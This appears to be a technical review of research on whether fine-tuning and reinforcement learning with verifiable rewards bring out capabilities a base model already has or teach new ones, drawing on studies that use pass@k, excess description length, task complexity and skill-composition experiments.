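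Comparing loss with other measures helps only a little, because loss has often changed independently of them. Mowshowitz observes that the loss of OpenAI's models changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and concludes that the company's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. In the clearest example, from Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), GPT-4o and o3, one of OpenAI's reasoning models, had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Lorica attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning.

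In 2026 the mismatch went the other way. Loss began to fall much faster, but two indices that combine many benchmarks, one from Epoch AI and one from METR, show no break in their trends. Techkoll reports METR's explanation, which is a hypothesis from an unfinished note. Models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, and progress in that skill can raise benchmark scores while the base model's loss hardly changes. If more of the progress in 2026 came from lower loss and less from better use of tokens, the indices could have stayed on trend even as loss fell faster.

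Pachocki thinks most other methods in AI are "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from training a predictor. This is a broader form of OpenAI's 2022 argument that fine-tuning "unlocks" what is already there. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, is less willing to judge a model by its loss. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, he calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but notes that it does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. Techkoll quotes him as adding that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly increased capability with almost no change in loss, so loss does not capture much of what makes models capable.

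The o3 comparison fits both views. If GPT-4o's base model could already do what o3 does, given the right prompting or many attempts, then reinforcement learning made an existing capability easier to elicit. Otherwise, it added a capability that loss does not measure. The equal losses show only that the improvement did not come from better prediction of text.

It is also unclear how general that improvement was. Epoch AI found that capabilities improved faster from about the time developers turned to reasoning models, heavier reinforcement learning and more computing per answer. But one of its four measures showed no acceleration. That measure was based on WeirdML, a test that gives a model five attempts to submit working code, without tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning may not have focused on working under such tight limits. If so, part of the acceleration on the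 other measures would come from training for the kind of work they test. Outsiders could check this by training old and new models equally for WeirdML, if the developers allowed it.

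## Does the amount of training needed show whether a capability was already there?

If a model already has a capability, a little training should be enough to bring it out, because the training only has to point the model to something it can do. Teaching it a new capability should take much more, because the training data must also supply the facts or the method. Measuring the amount of training would help with cases like Wang and Heckel's, where it was unclear whether 38,400 practice attempts at maths problems still counted as elicitation. But researchers have measured it in examples, weights and bits of information, and the answer depends on which unit they use.

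### A thousand examples

The best-known form of this idea is the superficial alignment hypothesis, proposed in *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023). It holds that a model's knowledge and capabilities are "learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that later training teaches the model which formats to use with people. If so, a small set of good examples should be enough for that later training.

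"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" tested this by fine-tuning LLaMA, a 65-billion-parameter base model from Meta, on 1,000 prompts and answers, without reinforcement learning. The researchers took 750 of these from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow and wrote most of the rest themselves, in the tone of a helpful assistant. Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other models on 300 new prompts. They judged LIMA's answer at least as good as text-davinci-003's 65% of the time and at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time. LIMA also tended to beat a version of the same base model tuned on 52,000 examples. It could hold a conversation without having seen one in fine-tuning, and adding 30 hand-written dialogues made it much better at this.

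As with InstructGPT, these are preferences, which reward style. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) instead used two tasks with right answers, GSM8K's maths problems and SubQA's multi-step questions. They fine-tuned one copy of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on LIMA's 1,000 examples and other copies on 1,000 examples of the task itself. GPT-4o also judged which answers were better.

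| | Trained on LIMA's examples | Trained on the task |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, correct | 14.7% | 46.5% |
| GSM8K, preferred by GPT-4o | 84.4% | 0.24% |
| SubQA, correct | 21% | 36% |
| SubQA, preferred by GPT-4o | 20% | 57% |

On maths, GPT-4o overwhelmingly preferred the model that solved less than a third as many problems.

Raghavendra and colleagues also varied the number of training examples, D. Accuracy, P, followed a power law, P ∝ D^(1/b), so each doubling of the data multiplies accuracy by the same factor (1.19 if b = 4). Formatting errors stopped falling after about 100 examples, but reasoning errors kept falling up to the full 7,500 maths problems. Raghavendra and colleagues call the superficial alignment hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification".

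Their results show that training on more than 100 examples can add further gains, but not that those gains are new capabilities, since training may only have made occasional successes more reliable. For example, they wrote questions about 100 news events from after March 2023, the model's knowledge cutoff, and the base model correctly answered 8% of the direct questions. After training on multi-step questions, with data that contained no news from after the cutoff, the model answered 32% correctly. The training could not have supplied the answers, so the model either guessed better or already had some of them.

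### The shortest program that does the job

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, argue that the two sides were talking past each other because the hypothesis never specified how well the model had to perform. They define the complexity of a task T at performance δ, given a model with weights θ, as

C(T_δ | θ) = the length in bits of the shortest program that uses θ and scores at least δ on T.

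The program may contain a prompt, a set of training examples or changes to the weights, so all three kinds of adaptation can be measured by program length. Under the hypothesis, many tasks that would need a very long program without a pretrained model need only a short one with it.

A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the score of Olmo 3, an open model with 32 billion parameters, to 72.2% on GSM8K. None of the base models in the study scored above 29.6% without help. Going from 72.2% to 78.4% took a program of about 1.2 million bits, or 150 kilobytes, and still larger programs hardly improved on that. Because a very small program produced most of the gain and the last few points required a much larger one, Zhou and colleagues and Raghavendra and colleagues could both be right about their own experiments.

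Vergara-Browne and colleagues also ran a control that most arguments of this kind lack. They applied the same methods to a 7-billion-parameter Olmo with random weights. Its best score on GSM8K was 1.1%, compared with 67.6% for the pretrained version, so the adaptation data could not teach school maths by itself. This proves that pretraining was necessary, but not that the ability was already there. Pretraining may have only prepared the model to learn maths from the adaptation data, as learning to read prepares a student to learn chemistry from a textbook.

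The team then compared base models with their developers' post-trained versions. The 7-billion-parameter base model needed about 5 million bits to reach its best GSM8K score, while the post-trained version improved little beyond 10,000 bits. Post-training had made the capability far easier to reach, but it also raised the best score that any program achieved. For SmolLM3, a smaller open model, that score rose from 58.4% to 82.8%, so both S₀ and S\* increased. Both developers had included GSM8K's training problems in post-training, which may account for part of both effects.

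Nobody can compute the shortest possible program, so every reported length is an upper bound, and a better method might find a shorter program. The length also doesn't include the computation used to find the program, which may be large even when the program is short.

### A handful of weights

Fine-tuning normally adjusts every weight in a model. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reports what happens when training may change only a few, picked at random. The measure is the share of the full improvement that survives:

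R = (score with few weights trained − base score) / (score with all weights trained − base score)

Training 10 to 100 weights recovered up to 50% of the improvement, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. In a model with a billion weights, 100 weights are one ten-millionth of the total.

A logistic curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off, fits the results. With the number of trained weights P on a logarithmic scale, such a curve has the form

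R(P) = 1 / (1 + (P½ / P)^k),

where P½ is the number that recovers half the improvement and k sets how steep the rise is. Suppose P½ is 100 and k is 0.64. Then 10 weights recover 19% of the improvement, 1,000 recover 81% and 10,000 recover 95%.

The good fit helps predict how many weights a task will need, but it doesn't prove that the capability was latent. R has to start near zero and end near one, and many processes follow an S-shaped curve between two such limits. The first half of the improvement might also come mostly from learning the format, which Raghavendra and colleagues found takes very few examples. A more convincing test would be to plot the same curve for something the model certainly lacks, such as invented facts, and show that learning it takes far more weights. The paper describes its finding only as a "potential route" to distinguishing elicitation from teaching.

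The number of weights needed also depends on the training method. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to bring a Qwen2.5 model with about 8 billion parameters to 91% on GSM8K by training 13 parameters (26 bytes). Supervised fine-tuning needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to do as well. The base model's latent abilities were the same either way, so the difference must come from the training. A plausible reason is that supervised fine-tuning makes a model imitate the wording of particular solutions, while reinforcement learning rewards it only for correct answers.

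Even so, 13 parameters can't hold much. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, estimated from controlled experiments that language models store about two bits of factual knowledge per parameter. At that rate, 13 parameters would store 26 bits, slightly less than an eight-digit phone number. If every bit of their 26 bytes were usable, they could store a text about as long as Kojima's prompt, "Let's think step by step". Neither is enough to explain how to solve school maths problems, so the method must have come from the pretrained weights. This is the best evidence for elicitation from any of the parameter counts. Their small size also matters for safety, because anyone who has the 13 numbers can text them to other users of the same model, even though finding them took a training run.

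### Counting the bits a model absorbs

A parameter can carry a lot of information or hardly any, so measuring the information directly would be better. Donoway, Joren and colleagues propose a way to do this for supervised fine-tuning in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026).

Each correct answer, or label, is first measured in bits. The calculation is like that for pretraining loss, but with logarithms to base 2, so a label to which the model gives a probability p counts as −log₂ p bits. A label with a probability of one half counts as 1 bit, and one the model was sure of counts as 0 bits.

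Suppose Alice has fine-tuned a model and wants Bob to have it too. Both start with the same base model and the same training questions, but only Alice has the answers. She can send Bob the answers instead of billions of new weights. She compresses the first answer using the base model's predictions, so that it takes few bits if the model expected it. Bob decodes it with his own copy, and both train on it in the same way, so their models stay identical. They use the updated models for the second answer, and so on. At the end Bob has Alice's model, and the bits she sent are those needed to encode each answer with the model as it was before training on that answer.

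Some of those bits taught the model nothing. If answers are partly unpredictable, they surprise even the finished model. Its average cost per label on new questions, the test loss, estimates this remainder, and subtracting it for each of the n examples leaves the excess description length:

EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n · L_test

Take four examples whose labels cost 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5 bits, and a final test loss of 0.4 bits:

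| Example | Probability of the right label before training on it | Cost in bits | Cost above the test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 50% | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 71% | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 71% | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Total | | 4.0 | 2.4 |

Alice sent 4 bits. Sending four new labels with the finished model would still take 1.6 bits, so the model absorbed the other 2.4 bits, which help it with questions it has not seen.

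Like the parameter count, the EDL depends on how the model is trained. Suppose a lower learning rate makes the same model improve more slowly, so that the labels take 2.0, 1.8, 1.5 and 1.2 bits to encode. Further passes through the data then bring it to the same test loss, but the EDL is now 4.9 bits, twice as much as before. Donoway and colleagues therefore advise keeping the training procedure fixed when comparing models or tasks.

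### Elicitation and teaching in bits

Donoway and colleagues use simple imaginary cases to work out what the measure should show. In one, the labels are coin flips. Encoding a flip takes 1 bit when the model first sees it, and encoding a new flip still takes 1 bit at the end of training, so the EDL is zero. Even if the model memorised a thousand flips, that would not help it predict the next one. Evaluators can check their own measurements by shuffling the labels of a real dataset, which should bring the EDL close to zero.

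In another case, a model can already apply eight rules, assigns them equal probability, and would give a different answer under each. The first label takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits to encode and reveals the right rule, so later labels take none. The total EDL is only 3 bits, yet the model now answers every question correctly. Elicitation should look like this, because the training only selects among things the model can already do. For example, a model could correctly answer "What is 2 + 2?" with "4" or "a simple addition problem", and one example shows which sort of answer the user wants.

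Donoway and colleagues also say that a yes-or-no label can give the model more than one bit of information about the rule. That is true of an unexpected label. If only one of the eight rules predicts "yes", a "yes" provides 3 bits. On average, though, a yes-or-no label can't provide more than one bit.

The measure can understate gains that apply only to rare inputs. A rule that saves Δ bits on a fraction π of questions lowers the average number of bits per question by only π · Δ. If training teaches a model to handle a dangerous kind of request that makes up 1% of the test, and this saves 5 bits on each such request, the average falls by 0.05 bits. An evaluator looking for a particular ability therefore needs a test made up of questions that require it.

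Training on a small dataset can also look like elicitation when the model has learned only the answer format. The model quickly learns to begin with "The answer is", which cuts its loss sharply, and further examples then seem to add little. Donoway and colleagues suggest scoring only the tokens that contain the answer, or teaching the format beforehand.

Their model of teaching has K separate concepts, and each training example illustrates one of them at random. Knowing a concept saves Δ bits on questions about it. With u = n/K, the average EDL per example is about

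EDL / n = (Δ / u) · [1 − (1 + u) · e^(−u)].

With 100 concepts and a saving of 1 bit, this gives 0.05 bits per example for a dataset of 10 examples, 0.30 bits for 179, and 0.10 bits for 1,000. The average rises at first because a model trained on only a few of the concepts still fails most new questions. It falls later because further examples repeat what the model has already learned. In elicitation, the average should fall from the start, because the first few examples produce most of the improvement. The total number of bits should also be small relative to the size of the improvement.

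Donoway and colleagues report both patterns in companion experiments on Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and a model trained on simple stories. In the most persuasive experiment, they first taught a model a skill, such as multiplication written with the usual symbol, and then fine-tuned it on a task that needed the skill. The information required fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100, and the pattern changed from teaching to elicitation. The researchers knew the capability was latent because they had taught it themselves, whereas in most studies nobody knows this independently.

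*Bits That Count* (2026) reports the same contrast in tasks including reading comprehension, science questions and following instructions. When a model already had the capability, a few bits from a single example were often enough to elicit a large part of its best performance.

These experiments leave intermediate cases unresolved. A model that knows 60 of the 100 concepts needs both elicitation and teaching, and its curve will lie somewhere between the curves for each. There is no agreed number of bits that separates elicitation from teaching. EDL also measures only how much a model's predictions improve, so it can't distinguish understanding from a statistical shortcut. It does not yet cover reinforcement learning, so it can't be applied to the 13-parameter result or to much of the post-training of recent models.

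### Facts the model half knows

Learning speed is a simpler sign of latent knowledge, since strengthening a fact the model already partly knows should take fewer repetitions than teaching it a new one. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, tested this with medical codes. The Human Phenotype Ontology, a standard list of signs and symptoms, gives each term a number, such as HP:0001251 for ataxia. The codes look arbitrary, so a model can hardly deduce one from the term.

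They asked Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, for the codes of 800 terms, and it got 22 right when it always chose the most probable token. They then sampled 50 answers for each term and counted the model as having latent knowledge if at least one was correct. Luck would rarely produce this result, since even a model that picked at random from the list's 18,961 real codes would hit the right one in 50 tries only about 0.3% of the time. They also fine-tuned the model on all 800 pairs for 20 epochs, or passes through the data, and tested it after each one.

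| | With latent knowledge | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to learn a code | 2.9 epochs | 11.4 epochs |
| Fastest rate of learning | 21.1% of codes per epoch | 9.7% of codes per epoch |
| Learned by the end | 98.4% | 69.7% |

The model learned codes faster when it had more latent knowledge of them. Codes it had produced in at least 10% of samples took 1.0 epoch to learn on average, compared with 3.4 for codes it had produced less often. Latent knowledge still mattered after the analysis adjusted for how often terms and codes appear in medical literature and databases, a necessary check because common terms might be both better known and easier to learn. In a typical epoch, the model was about 2.7 times as likely to learn a remaining code if it had latent knowledge of that code.

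The published percentages imply that codes without latent knowledge made up more than 90% of the total, so fine-tuning taught the model roughly 500 codes that it had not produced once in 50 attempts. The model may have had weak knowledge of some of them before fine-tuning, since zero successes in 50 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6%, but it would be odd to say the model could already recall them.

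In a second experiment, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi tested whether this training helped with codes outside the training data. They fine-tuned the model on 400 terms from the Gene Ontology, a similar list for biology, and tested it on others. At some point during training, the model correctly produced 22 of the 379 unseen codes it had previously got wrong. Fine-tuning thus brought out some codes that were not in the training data, but nearly all of them were among the 40 or so for which the model already had latent knowledge.

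Training also caused errors on Gene Ontology codes that the model had known at the start. It got 24 of these 43 codes wrong at some point during training, and codes missing from the training data were the most vulnerable. An average score would hide these losses because it combines them with the gains. The study used one model and one training set-up, and the speeds would change with a different learning rate.

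### Can a small amount of training teach much?

OpenAI argued in 2022 that fine-tuning can teach a model little because it uses less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi's training on medical codes is a counterexample. They trained a model on five wordings of each of 800 facts for 20 epochs, or 80,000 short prompts in all, and most of the facts were new to the model.

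Fine-tuning's share of compute is a poor measure of how much a model can learn from it. Full fine-tuning can change all 175 billion of GPT-3's weights, which could store 350 billion bits at two bits each. The training data sets a much tighter limit, because a model can't absorb more information from its examples than they contain. LIMA's examples come to about 750,000 tokens. If we assume, for illustration, that the base model needed an average of two bits to predict each token, the examples would contain 1.5 million bits. But picking one medical code out of 18,961 takes about 14 bits, so even that would be enough to specify around 100,000 codes.

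The number of bits alone therefore can't show whether a capability was latent. The 4,358 bits that brought Olmo 3 to 72.2% on school maths could instead have specified about 300 codes. Those codes would answer only about 300 questions, and each further code would need more bits. The maths program, by contrast, improved the model's answers to problems that the program didn't contain, so most of what it takes to solve them must have come from the model.

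Even a broad improvement from little information doesn't prove that the capability was already there, because some general methods can be described briefly. The rule for a new cipher, for example, fits into one sentence and works on every message. A model that learns the rule from a few examples already had the parts, such as the alphabet and counting, but may never have combined them that way. The number of bits doesn't show whether the model selected a finished skill or assembled one from parts, and people disagree about whether assembling one counts as elicitation.

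InstructGPT improved even on code and languages that were rare in its fine-tuning data, and this breadth supports OpenAI's conclusion better than the 2% figure does. OpenAI could check part of this by calculating the EDL of the supervised stage from its own records. It would need only the loss on each of the 13,000 demonstrations when the model first saw it and the finished model's loss on new demonstrations.

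## Do reasoning models solve problems that their base models cannot?

Reasoning models are language models trained to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI's o1 was one of the first. Much of their training is reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Excess description length does not yet cover this kind of training, so researchers have instead studied its effect by giving a reasoning model and its base model many attempts at the same problems and recording which problems each model solves at least once.

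### Learning from checked answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses a set of problems and a program that can check the answers, for example by comparing a number with the known solution or by running code against tests. The model makes several attempts at each problem. A correct attempt earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. The method doesn't need the human judgements used in RLHF. It also never shows the model a worked solution, as supervised fine-tuning does, so the model has to learn from its own attempts.

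Most of the studies discussed here use an algorithm called GRPO, which compares each attempt with the others at the same problem:

advantage = (reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

Training raises the probability of attempts with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the rest. If two attempts out of eight are correct, each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will have at least one success in about 8% of groups of eight attempts, while a model that solves it once in a million attempts would need about 125,000 groups, on average, to get one success.

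### Counting the problems solved in k attempts

The usual measure of what a model can ever solve is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, then for that problem

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p at 1%, this gives 1% for a single attempt and about 92% for 256 attempts.

Nobody knows p in advance, and making exactly k attempts gives a noisy result. Evaluators therefore make a larger number of attempts, n, and count the correct ones, c. They then calculate how often a random choice of k attempts from the n would include a success:

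pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Suppose 2 of 10 attempts are correct and k is 3. There are 120 possible choices and 56 of them contain no correct attempt, so the estimate is 53%. Putting the observed 20% into the simpler formula gives 49%, and that shortcut is too low on average.

A benchmark score is an average over problems, and which of two models scores higher can change as the number of attempts per problem, k, grows. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 10% of the time, and training raises one to 90% but lowers the other to zero. With one attempt per problem, the trained model averages 45% and the base model 10%. With 64 attempts, the base model almost certainly solves both problems, while the trained model can solve at most one.

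### How far a reward can raise a rare answer

Developers often penalise a model for moving too far from its starting point, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT. Li and Liu set out what the best possible result looks like under such a penalty. Each answer's probability is multiplied by a factor that depends on its reward:

new probability = old probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

Here β is the strength of the penalty, and Z rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. With β = 0.2, the formula multiplies a correct answer's probability by e⁵, or about 148, before rescaling.

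| Chance of a correct answer before | After | pass@256 before | pass@256 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 60% | 92% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.5% | 2.5% | 98% |
| 1 in a million | 0.015% | 0.03% | 3.7% |

An answer at 1% becomes the model's usual answer, but an answer at one in a million remains very rare. The row between them shows how pass@k can be misread. In 256 attempts, the base model would almost always fail that problem and the trained model would almost always solve it, although training has only reweighted answers. The problem has entered the model's accessible support at a budget of 256 attempts, but it was already in the base model's accessible support at a budget of 30,000.

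Real training can fall short of this formula because an answer the model never samples earns no reward. The formula also implies that a correct answer becomes more likely on every problem, so when pass@k falls, reweighting alone cannot be the cause.

### Base models catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) began the current debate in April of that year with a comparison in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. For mathematics, they compared Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and several Qwen2.5 models (7 to 32 billion) each with a version that another team had trained with RLVR. The six benchmarks ranged from GSM8K's school problems to the AIME competition. The researchers also tested models on programming and on maths problems with pictures. Both models in a pair got the same prompt, without worked examples, and up to 1,024 attempts per problem.

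The RLVR models did better than their base models with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then moved ahead as the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a benchmark that includes many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter RLVR model solved 19 of the 30 problems at least once, and its base model solved those 19 and four more. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR helps a model find solutions it could already produce, but narrows the range of problems it can solve.

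They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The one-attempt score nearly tripled, while coverage fell by 5 points, mostly late in training. Versions trained with six different algorithms had pass@256 scores between 67.0% and 69.7% on the same test. On MATH500, all six beat the base model, by up to 1.2 points. These figures are better evidence that RLVR added little coverage than that it always reduces coverage.

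The penalty in the reweighting formula cannot explain these results, because the team left it out. Adding a small one barely changed the one-attempt score but made pass@128 much worse. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* suggests that the losses more likely occur because training maximises the average reward over all problems. The model uses the same weights for all of them, so improving on most can damage performance on a few. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds the damage mainly on problems that the base model rarely solves, where training makes the model settle on one approach and abandon another that sometimes worked.

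A model can reach a correct answer through bad reasoning, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems, those that a model got right less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, the base model solved 25 such problems and had at least one sound solution for 24 of them. The RLVR model also solved 25 and had at least one sound solution for 23. On AIME 2024, after the team removed problems whose answers were easy to guess, the base model had sound solutions for five of six problems and the RLVR model for four of six.

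In another, weaker check, they measured how well the base model predicted the RLVR model's solutions and found that it assigned them about the same probability as its own more typical solutions. The check covered only two problems, and it averaged over all the tokens in a solution, which hides the few unlikely ones. If a 1,000-token solution depends on five tokens to which the base model gives a 10% chance each, those tokens make the solution 100,000 times less likely but raise the average loss by only about 0.01. Experiments that replace individual tokens examine such choices more directly.

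Distillation, in which a developer fine-tunes one model on solutions written by a stronger one (the teacher), gave a different result. DeepSeek had distilled its reasoning model R1 into a Qwen maths model with 7 billion parameters, and the distilled model stayed well above the base model however many attempts both had. Oat-Zero, an RLVR version of the same base model, did not keep such a lead. The distilled model also kept a lead with Wang and Heckel's equal preparation.

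The teacher's solutions can contain steps that the student would almost never have sampled, and supervised training makes those steps more likely without the student having to sample them first. Li and Liu make the same point more generally, arguing that what supervised fine-tuning can add depends on where the demonstrations come from, not on imitation itself. The comparison does not show which part of R1's solutions mattered, because they supplied both mathematical steps and the habit of writing at length.

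### Lucky guesses

Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right answer 64% of the time. A base model that guesses sensibly would do better. Pass@k may therefore reflect luck more as the number of attempts increases.

It can be hard to tell whether a base model has solved a problem, as one base-model solution that Yue and colleagues print as correct shows. The problem asks how many residents of a town own all four of certain items. The model sets up the right equation but gets the arithmetic wrong. On its third try it returns to that equation, adds up the owners to 1,924 instead of 2,024, and then subtracts 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel, giving the correct answer, 73.

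In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) proposed a stricter metric, CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt as successful only if both the answer and the chain of thought are correct. There were too many solutions to check by hand, so they had an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 check each one several times. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, which was trained from it with RLVR.

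The base model caught up with the RLVR model on the ordinary count, as before, but on the strict count the RLVR model kept a clear lead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The 2025 result is the better evidence because that competition took place after the base model's training data ended. The two models differed little on MATH-500 and AMC23, where the base model found sound solutions within a few tries, and RLVR brought no improvement on Minerva. Wen and colleagues attribute this to DAPO's training data, which consisted of maths problems with whole-number answers.

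The strict count depends on the judge's accuracy. With 1,024 attempts, one mistaken approval is enough to count a problem as solved. A judge trained on R1's orderly solutions might also mark down a base model's untidy but valid work. The team guarded against these errors by repeating the checks, requiring unanimity in one version of the count, and reading some of the hardest cases themselves.

Guessing also cannot explain the programming results, because a wrong program almost never passes all the tests by luck. Yue and colleagues saw the same crossing in programming, although the starting models in those comparisons had already been through instruction tuning or distillation. Wen and colleagues cite a conflicting result from another team, whose RLVR model kept its lead on a newer set of programming problems. Luck therefore explains part of the base models' recovery on AIME, but not the whole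 pattern.

Wen and colleagues also explain how rewarding only answers can improve reasoning. If sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than unsound reasoning, sound attempts earn more than the group's average, and GRPO makes them more likely. This effect is weak once most answers are right. When the team repeated DAPO's training, the model eventually answered most of the easier training problems correctly every time, but a substantial share of its solutions still contained faulty reasoning.

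### Longer and broader training

RLVR may need more training time to produce new reasoning patterns. Wen and colleagues describe a project called ProRL, in which Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained for longer and reported such patterns. Liu and colleagues suspected that earlier experiments had kept to one field, such as mathematics, and had stopped before the model could explore enough. But they too acknowledged some loss of coverage as measured by pass@k.

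More training steps alone are unlikely to expand what a model can do, since coverage fell as training went on in Yue and colleagues' runs. Giving the model 32 attempts per training problem instead of 8 raised pass@128 slightly, but not above the base model's. If ProRL did expand what its model could do, the range of tasks and the way the team controlled the training probably mattered as much as the number of steps.

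### Building new skills from old ones

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, suspected that base models were already too good at public benchmarks to gain much from RLVR. They therefore invented a task with 25 functions that change a string of letters, for example by removing adjacent duplicates, and gave each function a meaningless name such as func_16. They taught Llama 3.1 8B what each function does, and then hid the definitions. Next they trained the model with RLVR on problems that nest two functions, such as func_2(func_16(x)), and tested it on functions held out of this second stage.

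One comparison model received RLVR training on single functions only. Another received rejection fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate its own correct attempts.

| Functions nested in the test | RLVR on single functions | Rejection fine-tuning on pairs | RLVR on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | below 25% | 15% | 64% |
| 3 | near zero | at most 2.6% | 27% |

The model trained on pairs could handle deeper nesting than it was trained on, and so could a model trained with RLVR on a mixture of single functions and pairs. On problems with five functions, the mixture-trained model's lead over the starting model grew from 4 points at one attempt to about 25 points at 1,024, the opposite of the trend Yue and colleagues found. On problems with one or two functions, the lead shrank with more attempts, as it had on public benchmarks. The same training can therefore look like elicitation on easy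 problems and like a new capability on hard ones, and a benchmark that combines easy and hard problems will obscure the difference.

The skill even carried over to Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. A model that could already do basic Countdown solved 17% of the three-number puzzles before RLVR on strings and 35% afterwards. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained models on Countdown and found that they could solve puzzles with more numbers than those in training and with new arrangements of operations, though some lopsided arrangements remained difficult.

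The string experiment has a less impressive interpretation. In more than half of its failures on three nested functions, the starting model ignored the nesting altogether. On Harding and Sharadin's account, such an output is not an attempt at the problem, so it is weak evidence of whether the model could have solved it. The first training stage used only single functions and may have taught the model to expect one function at a time. Researchers could test this by prompting the starting model to work from the innermost function outwards. If the prompt recovered most of the gain, RLVR would mainly have stopped the model from treating nested functions as single ones.

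*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* describes how a model can gain a capability without learning a new method. If a model gets each step of a five-step problem right 30% of the time, it solves the problem 0.3⁵ = 0.24% of the time. If it gets each step right 70% of the time, it solves the problem 16.8% of the time. To test this, the researchers trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on single operations in four invented algebraic systems, then gave them problems with two to five operations. The product of the success rates on single operations predicted performance on the longer problems well, with correlations of 0.69 to 0.96.

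Whether this counts as creating a capability depends on how many attempts the base model gets. The paper treats a problem with a success rate of 0.24% as impossible for the base model, on the grounds that 128 attempts would find no solution, but they would find one about 27% of the time. About 1,200 attempts would find one 95% of the time. But each further step makes the base model's task much harder. With ten steps, the rates are 0.0006% and 2.8%, and the base model would need about half a million attempts for the same 95% chance.

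### When combination fails

Other experiments found no such growth. *OMEGA* (2025) used RLVR to train models separately on each of two mathematical skills. The models often scored above 69% on each skill but usually failed on problems that needed both, and they stayed near zero on most problems that called for a new strategy. Yuan and colleagues' explanation is that nothing in such training rewards combining skills. The model they trained on single functions failed in the same way. The algebra models may have avoided this failure because they already knew how to chain operations and their only problem was making too many mistakes along the way.

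In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) controlled which strategies a small Qwen model had learned before RLVR. They invented an arithmetic with scrambled number symbols, whose problems can be solved forwards from the start or backwards from the result. Each strategy suits one of the two types of problem. They taught some models one strategy and others both, then trained all of them with RLVR on longer problems. The scores of models taught both strategies rose to at least 95%, because these models learned when to use each one. The scores of models taught only one levelled off at about 50% or 60%. These models did not improve on the type of problem that their strategy did not suit, and none of them developed the missing strategy.

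In *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026), Ma and Anand had models write programs from a fixed set of 119 basic operations on coloured grids. RLVR slightly raised the likelihood of programs that combined two operations, but brought no detectable gain on programs that combined three. Rewarding partly correct programs did not help either. Models trained on 2.5 times as much supervised data did as well with 64 attempts as RLVR models did with 512.

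Differences in what models know before RLVR seem to explain much of the disagreement. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) compared two models before and after the same RLVR. One had learned the separate skills, and its RLVR version's lead over it grew with the number of attempts. The other had already practised the combined task, and it matched its RLVR version within 32 attempts. Knowing the separate skills is not always enough, since the model must also sometimes combine them correctly. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that a model trained with RLVR alone stayed below 3% on chains of four string functions, where correct attempts were rare. After supervised practice with combinations raised the model to about 40%, RLVR raised it further to about 50%.

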